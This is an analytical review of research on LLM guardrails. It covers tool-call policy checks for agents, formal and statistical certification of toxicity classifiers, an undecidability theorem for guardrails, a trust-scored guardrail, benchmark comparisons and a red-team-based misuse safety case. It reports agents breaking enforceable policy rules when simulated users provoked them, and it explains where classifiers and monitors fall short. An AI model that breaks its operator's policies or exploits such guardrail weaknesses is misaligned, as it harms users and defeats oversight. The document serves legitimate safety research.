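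Hong and colleagues then examined three sets of precise requirements, for an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. The share was 86% for the airline and in-car assistants but 60% for the medical assistant, whose policy the researchers had generated with language models. Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before the agent cancels it.

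Without these checks, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, even though their instructions usually contained the whole policy. The highest figure comes from medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to provoke a violation. The checks reject any call that breaks an enforceable rule, so they necessarily reduced these violations to zero.

Task success did not fall when the checks were added. With GPT-5, it rose from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks, from 59% to 72% on the in-car tasks and from 59% to 67% on the medical tasks, though the airline gain could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent whose call is rejected gets an explanation and can try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result.

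These results don't transfer directly to Dong and colleagues' subject, which was mostly free text. Code can compare the named fields in a tool call with a database, but a paragraph of advice has no such fields. The requirements that Hong and colleagues could not enforce included keeping a neutral tone, avoiding invented facts, and anything that depended on common sense. Preventing hallucination is one of the 2024 paper's four central requirements, and detecting hate speech calls for similar judgement.

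The study also suggests that it is better to divide work between symbolic and learned components by how precisely a requirement can be stated than by how common the case is. Dong and colleagues proposed that learned components handle common cases and symbolic components handle rare ones. A rule against refunding a flight that has already departed is precise, so it is worth writing in code however often it applies. Learned classifiers are more useful where nobody can state the requirement precisely.

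### What a formal analysis of classifiers found

Hong and colleagues' checks come with a guarantee because people can read the code and see what it will reject. Proving anything about a trained classifier is much harder. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to do so for three classifiers they had trained using the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

Such a classifier first converts a prompt into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Its final layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers and turns it into a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues analysed only this final layer. They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points. Because the score always rises with the weighted sum, the lowest score in the box is at a corner that a short calculation can find. If the score at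 that corner is above the threshold for "harmful", the classifier will flag every point in the box, including points for prompts nobody has tried.

Every configuration failed, whether the researchers used one large box or several small ones. One possible reason is that a box also encloses empty space, and nobody can convert a failing point back into text to see whether a real prompt would land there. But Kezins and colleagues also found a simpler reason, which is that some of the toxic prompts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the threshold. A box around all 10,000 points has to contain these misclassified prompts, so it cannot pass. The team could have found this weakness without a proof by running the classifier on the same prompts.

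The researchers also tried a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. They fitted a statistical distribution to the toxic points and calculated how much of it lay above the threshold. The figure was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its figure to 100%, but judging by their accuracy figures, BERT then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test prompts, up from 6.

For Dong and colleagues, the study is discouraging but far from decisive, because it covers only toxicity, leaves out most of each network, and does not include Llama Guard or Anthropic's classifiers. It does show why a good test score is not a guarantee. The Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic prompts in a separate test, but a clean result on 100 random prompts shows only that the miss rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Dong and colleagues wanted developers to make this kind of statement, and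 a stronger one requires a larger sample.

### What the undecidability theorem rules out

Amer and colleagues prove a limit on guarantees. A perfect guardrail, which blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, can exist only for a policy that an algorithm can decide. If the model can produce any finite text, such a guardrail would itself be an algorithm that decides the policy.

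Some policies are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly judge every case. For example, a program might run a second program to the end and then delete the user's files. To know whether it will delete anything, a guard must know whether the second program ever finishes, and no algorithm can determine that for all programs. A policy that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and no true one is also undecidable, so a perfect filter for factual errors is impossible in general. The theorem is less informative about hate speech or bad advice, because its result on harmful messages assumes a recipient who carries out any encoded instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues stress that this is not a theorem about persuading people.

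For an undecidable policy, a developer can still build a guard that never passes a forbidden output, but it will also block infinitely many permitted ones. The simplest such guard blocks everything, and a better one passes only texts from a verified list. Blocking infinitely many permitted outputs may be less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because nearly all of them could be texts the model almost never writes. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some guard of this kind blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes, although no general algorithm can construct it.

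Exact guards also exist in principle when outputs have a maximum length, as they do in real systems, because a table could list the right verdict for each of the finitely many possible texts. This is little help in practice because an alphabet of 26 letters and a space already gives about 10¹⁴³ texts of 100 characters, and no general method can fill in such tables for every length if the policy is undecidable.

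Control over actions is more practical. A monitor can watch a program run and stop it just before it deletes a file, whereas no guard can always tell from the program's text alone whether it will ever do so. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact if somebody has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop every one. This proof gives theoretical support to Hong and colleagues' checks on tool calls.

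Most of what Dong and colleagues hoped for is still possible under the theorem, because they asked developers to show that failures are rare, not that they never happen, and the theorem sets no minimum for a guardrail's average error. Statistical certification remains harder against determined attackers. Even the 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's final system don't certify a limit on what a more skilled attacker could do, because they came from one group of people who could learn from each failure, not from a random sample of attacks.

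## How the paper was received and whether its process was adopted

Three papers from 2024 that cite the position paper neither dispute its argument where they cite it nor carry out the development process it proposes.

Niknazar, Haley and colleagues (2024) built a guardrail for American schools. Their paper, *Building a Domain-specific Guardrail Model in Production*, briefly but accurately cites Dong and colleagues for the point that ethical requirements such as fairness are hard to specify in a form that developers can act on.

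Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science*, make more use of the paper by Dong and co-authors. They fairly credit it with the observation that fairness, privacy and robustness can conflict, and with the proposal for a multidisciplinary approach that joins symbolic and learned methods. They also cite it for the claim that external filters can slow a system down, which the cited paper's main text does not discuss. Their own framework adds requirements specific to science, such as keeping answers up to date and attributing findings correctly. Its "conflict resolution" mostly means reconciling contradictory research results, rather than conflicting requirements. They left testing to future work.

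The third paper, *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (Chua, Li and colleagues, 2024), misdescribes the argument. It cites Dong and colleagues as an example of building rails directly into an application's logic, which they don't propose. The closest thing in their paper is the description of Guardrails AI, whose guard wraps the call to the model. The citing sentence also doesn't mention that their paper is about requirements and verification.

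### The authors' own survey

Pantha and colleagues took their definition of a guardrail and their comparison of tools from *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) rather than from the position paper. Seven of the position paper's nine authors wrote this survey with five new colleagues and released it in June 2024. It repeats much of the earlier argument word for word, adds legality and robustness to the list of possible requirements, and reviews six tools instead of three.

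The new tools do different jobs. TruLens scores an application's answers, for example by checking whether the retrieved documents support them. Guidance AI lets a developer mix fixed text, program logic and generated text, and force the generated parts to fit a pattern. LMQL, from ETH Zurich, extends Python with queries whose constraints rule out certain words as the model writes.

The survey's comparison table also has problems. It credits all six tools with handling both hallucination and toxicity, and none with robustness. The hallucination entry for Llama Guard is doubtful because that classifier has no outside source to check facts against. TruLens is an odd inclusion among guardrails because, by the survey's own account, it is not designed to constrain a model's inputs or outputs. Pantha and colleagues reproduced the table, including the doubtful entries.

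### A guardrail that depends on who is asking

Hu, Dong and Huang, who co-wrote the position paper, tried to put part of its argument into practice in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024). They start with the example of a police officer who needs information about crime that a filter would refuse to everyone. Their system gives each user a trust score between 0 and 1 and answers a sensitive request only if the score reaches a threshold. Users with higher scores get more detailed material.

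The score T combines two kinds of trust:

T = η × AT + (1 − η) × DT

Authority-verified trust (AT) comes from third parties that vouch for the user, such as a university that confirms an email address. Direct trust (DT) comes from the user's past messages. The weight η depends on how reliable the authority is.

Direct trust rises with the number of safe messages, a, and falls with the number of unsafe ones, b. Older messages count for less. A consistency score, c, measures how closely the current message resembles earlier ones:

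DT = (a + w × c + 1) / (a + n × b + 2)

The constant w sets how much consistency matters, and n sets how much unsafe messages matter. In an invented example, a user has sent eight safe messages, c is 0.8, w is 1 and n is 3. Direct trust is then 9.8/10, or 0.98. One unsafe message lowers it to 9.8/13, or about 0.75.

The most trusted users lose this protection because when a top-ranked authority vouches for someone, η is 1 and direct trust drops out of the formula. With only one such authority, the rest of the formula is the authority's rating multiplied by the relevance of the user's field to the question. The user's behaviour then has no effect on the score, and the main safeguard is that the system rechecks credentials after every ten high-risk interactions.

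Hu and colleagues tested the system on 520 harmful prompts with invented user profiles. The table shows how often several guardrails let a high-trust user's harmful prompts through.

| System | Prompts in the user's field | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-based guardrail | 97.53% | 0.83% |
| Llama Guard | 96.30% | 89.94% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 48.15% | 40.94% |
| GPT-4 | 27.16% | 3.07% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.32% | 3.63% |

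The trust-based system clearly distinguishes between fields, as its designers intended, but it is questionable whether it should let through 97.53% of the prompts in a user's field. The prompts came from benchmarks of harmful and toxic requests, and the test treats nearly all of them as legitimate if the user has the right profession. In a separate demonstration, a chemist with a score above 0.8 could get some information about making bombs, and one with a score above 0.95 could get more dangerous details. Hu and colleagues do not describe a multidisciplinary group that justified these limits.

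The system may also conflict with the fairness requirement. Authorities can report attributes such as social reputation and family background, and a guardrail that used these could give two equally qualified people different answers.

### How the school guardrail set its requirements

Niknazar and colleagues, from the company Emergence AI and Stanford University, describe a system built for production, which makes their work a useful check on practice in 2024. They listed five requirements for a guardrail in schools: meeting the district's safety needs, suiting the pupils' ages, explaining its verdicts, following the curriculum, and applying a baseline "constitution" that each district could adapt to local, state and federal rules. They addressed the first three and left the curriculum and the constitution to future work.

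To turn these requirements into training data, the team chose 100 unsafe topics, 50 controversial or irrelevant ones and 120 safe ones, and assembled 23,304 queries. They adapted the attributes the model scores, such as violence and religion, from Google Cloud's list. They included "divorce and separation" among the inappropriate topics, which could protect a young child from an upsetting conversation or turn away a child whose parents are separating. Dong and colleagues wanted a group to make and defend this kind of decision, but Niknazar and colleagues don't report consulting teachers, parents or pupils about it.

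The requirements for speed were much more exact. The main service had to handle 50 queries a second, with a median response time of one second and 99.99% availability. The paper gives no matching target for the share of inappropriate messages the guardrail could miss. To make the model faster, the team cut its prompt from 397 tokens (short pieces of text) to 100 and abbreviated its output. The model then caught 74.2% of inappropriate messages, down from 80.8%, and wrongly flagged 6.4% of acceptable ones, down from 7.6%. Niknazar and colleagues reported this trade-off and called it balanced. With a written limit on misses, they could have said whether the faster version was good enough for a school.

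### Measuring the trade-off

By 2025, researchers were measuring conflicts between requirements more systematically. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* compares 22 guardrail configurations on five sets of attacks and five sets of mostly ordinary or harmless-but-sensitive prompts. The configurations include dedicated classifiers, commercial services, and general language models used as moderators with a simple prompt, a detailed prompt, or instructions to reason step by step. The paper scores each configuration with a weighted F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect classification.

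The averages below come from the published scores and give each test set equal weight.

| Guardrail | Attacks | Ordinary and sensitive prompts | Seconds per attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI's service | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Llama Guard | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
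| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple prompt | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed prompt | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.86 |

Azure's and Amazon's products fail in opposite ways. Azure's scored 1.000 on a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, but 0.010 on a set of attacks. Amazon's scored 0.922 on those attacks, but 0.112 on a public collection of chatbot prompts. If every prompt in that collection was harmless, Amazon's product let through only about 6% of them.

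Dong et al. hypothesize that any reduction in risk must make a guardrail less useful, less convenient or slower. The Gemini results support this only in part. Step-by-step reasoning caught more attacks but took longer and did worse on acceptable prompts. However, the detailed prompt did better than the simple one on all five sets of attacks without lowering the average on the other sets, and it added less than 0.2 seconds per attack prompt. A poorly configured guardrail can evidently be improved a good deal without a significant trade-off.

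On these averages, leaving speed aside, only three of the 22 configurations lie on the Pareto front: Enkrypt AI's service, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with detailed prompts. Enkrypt's result calls for caution because its employees wrote the paper and its researchers created three of the five attack sets. On the other two sets, NeMo Guardrails averaged 0.93 and Enkrypt's service 0.89. The published tables also give no confidence limits, so they fall short of the statistical certification that Dong and colleagues wanted.

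In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to combine conflicting safeguards. A "decision gate" screens a robot's plans, and an "action gate" limits its movements. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. If each gate applies its strictest rule separately, the robot may freeze with the pan in its hands. But if the gates share information, the decision gate can let the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep it a metre from the child. This proposal is clearer than the position paper about how safeguards might work together, but neither paper tests its ideas in an experiment.

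### The safety case for safeguards against misuse

Dong and colleagues said little about the safety argument that should conclude the process, but the idea was already established in engineering. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a "safety case" from a 2017 UK Ministry of Defence standard. Later work on AI safety cases could therefore draw on this engineering tradition without being influenced by the position paper.

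*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example of such an argument. A hypothetical developer has a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold. The safeguards include classifiers on inputs and outputs, refusal training, identity checks and account bans.

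The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain answers, and the developer records how many requests each member fulfils over time. Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer instead tells members when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. The size of the penalty depends on how long a separate team takes to get around the identity checks.

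An "uplift model" then converts this effort into risk. It combines how long novices are willing to spend with their chance of success after a given time. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 novices attempt an attack, that half give up after one month and the other half after six, and that getting past the safeguards takes two months.

| Situation | Success within one month | Success within six months | Expected successes |
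|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0% | 2% | 1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 6 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 7% | 3.5 |

The safeguards stop the impatient group from getting any help and leave the others with four useful months. They halve the added risk, from 5 extra successes to 2.5. If the developer had set the limit at one extra success, it could not release the model.

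Unlike a miss rate, this shows whether the safeguards are strong enough to prevent harm by people who keep trying. Clymer and colleagues also extend the argument to the period after release. The red team keeps looking for weaknesses, and the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. In their example, the developer has a month to respond, so the forecast must cover at least the next month.

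The conclusion depends on several claims that are hard to verify. The red team must be at least as capable as real attackers, the requests must represent what attackers would ask, and experts must estimate how much time novices would spend. The case also assumes that the model adds risk only by helping novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The risk from a well-funded group would need a separate argument.

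Their safety case is more developed than anything in the position paper, but it covers only one requirement, a limit on expected harm. It sets no limit on refusals of acceptable requests, so a developer could satisfy it by blocking every question about biology.
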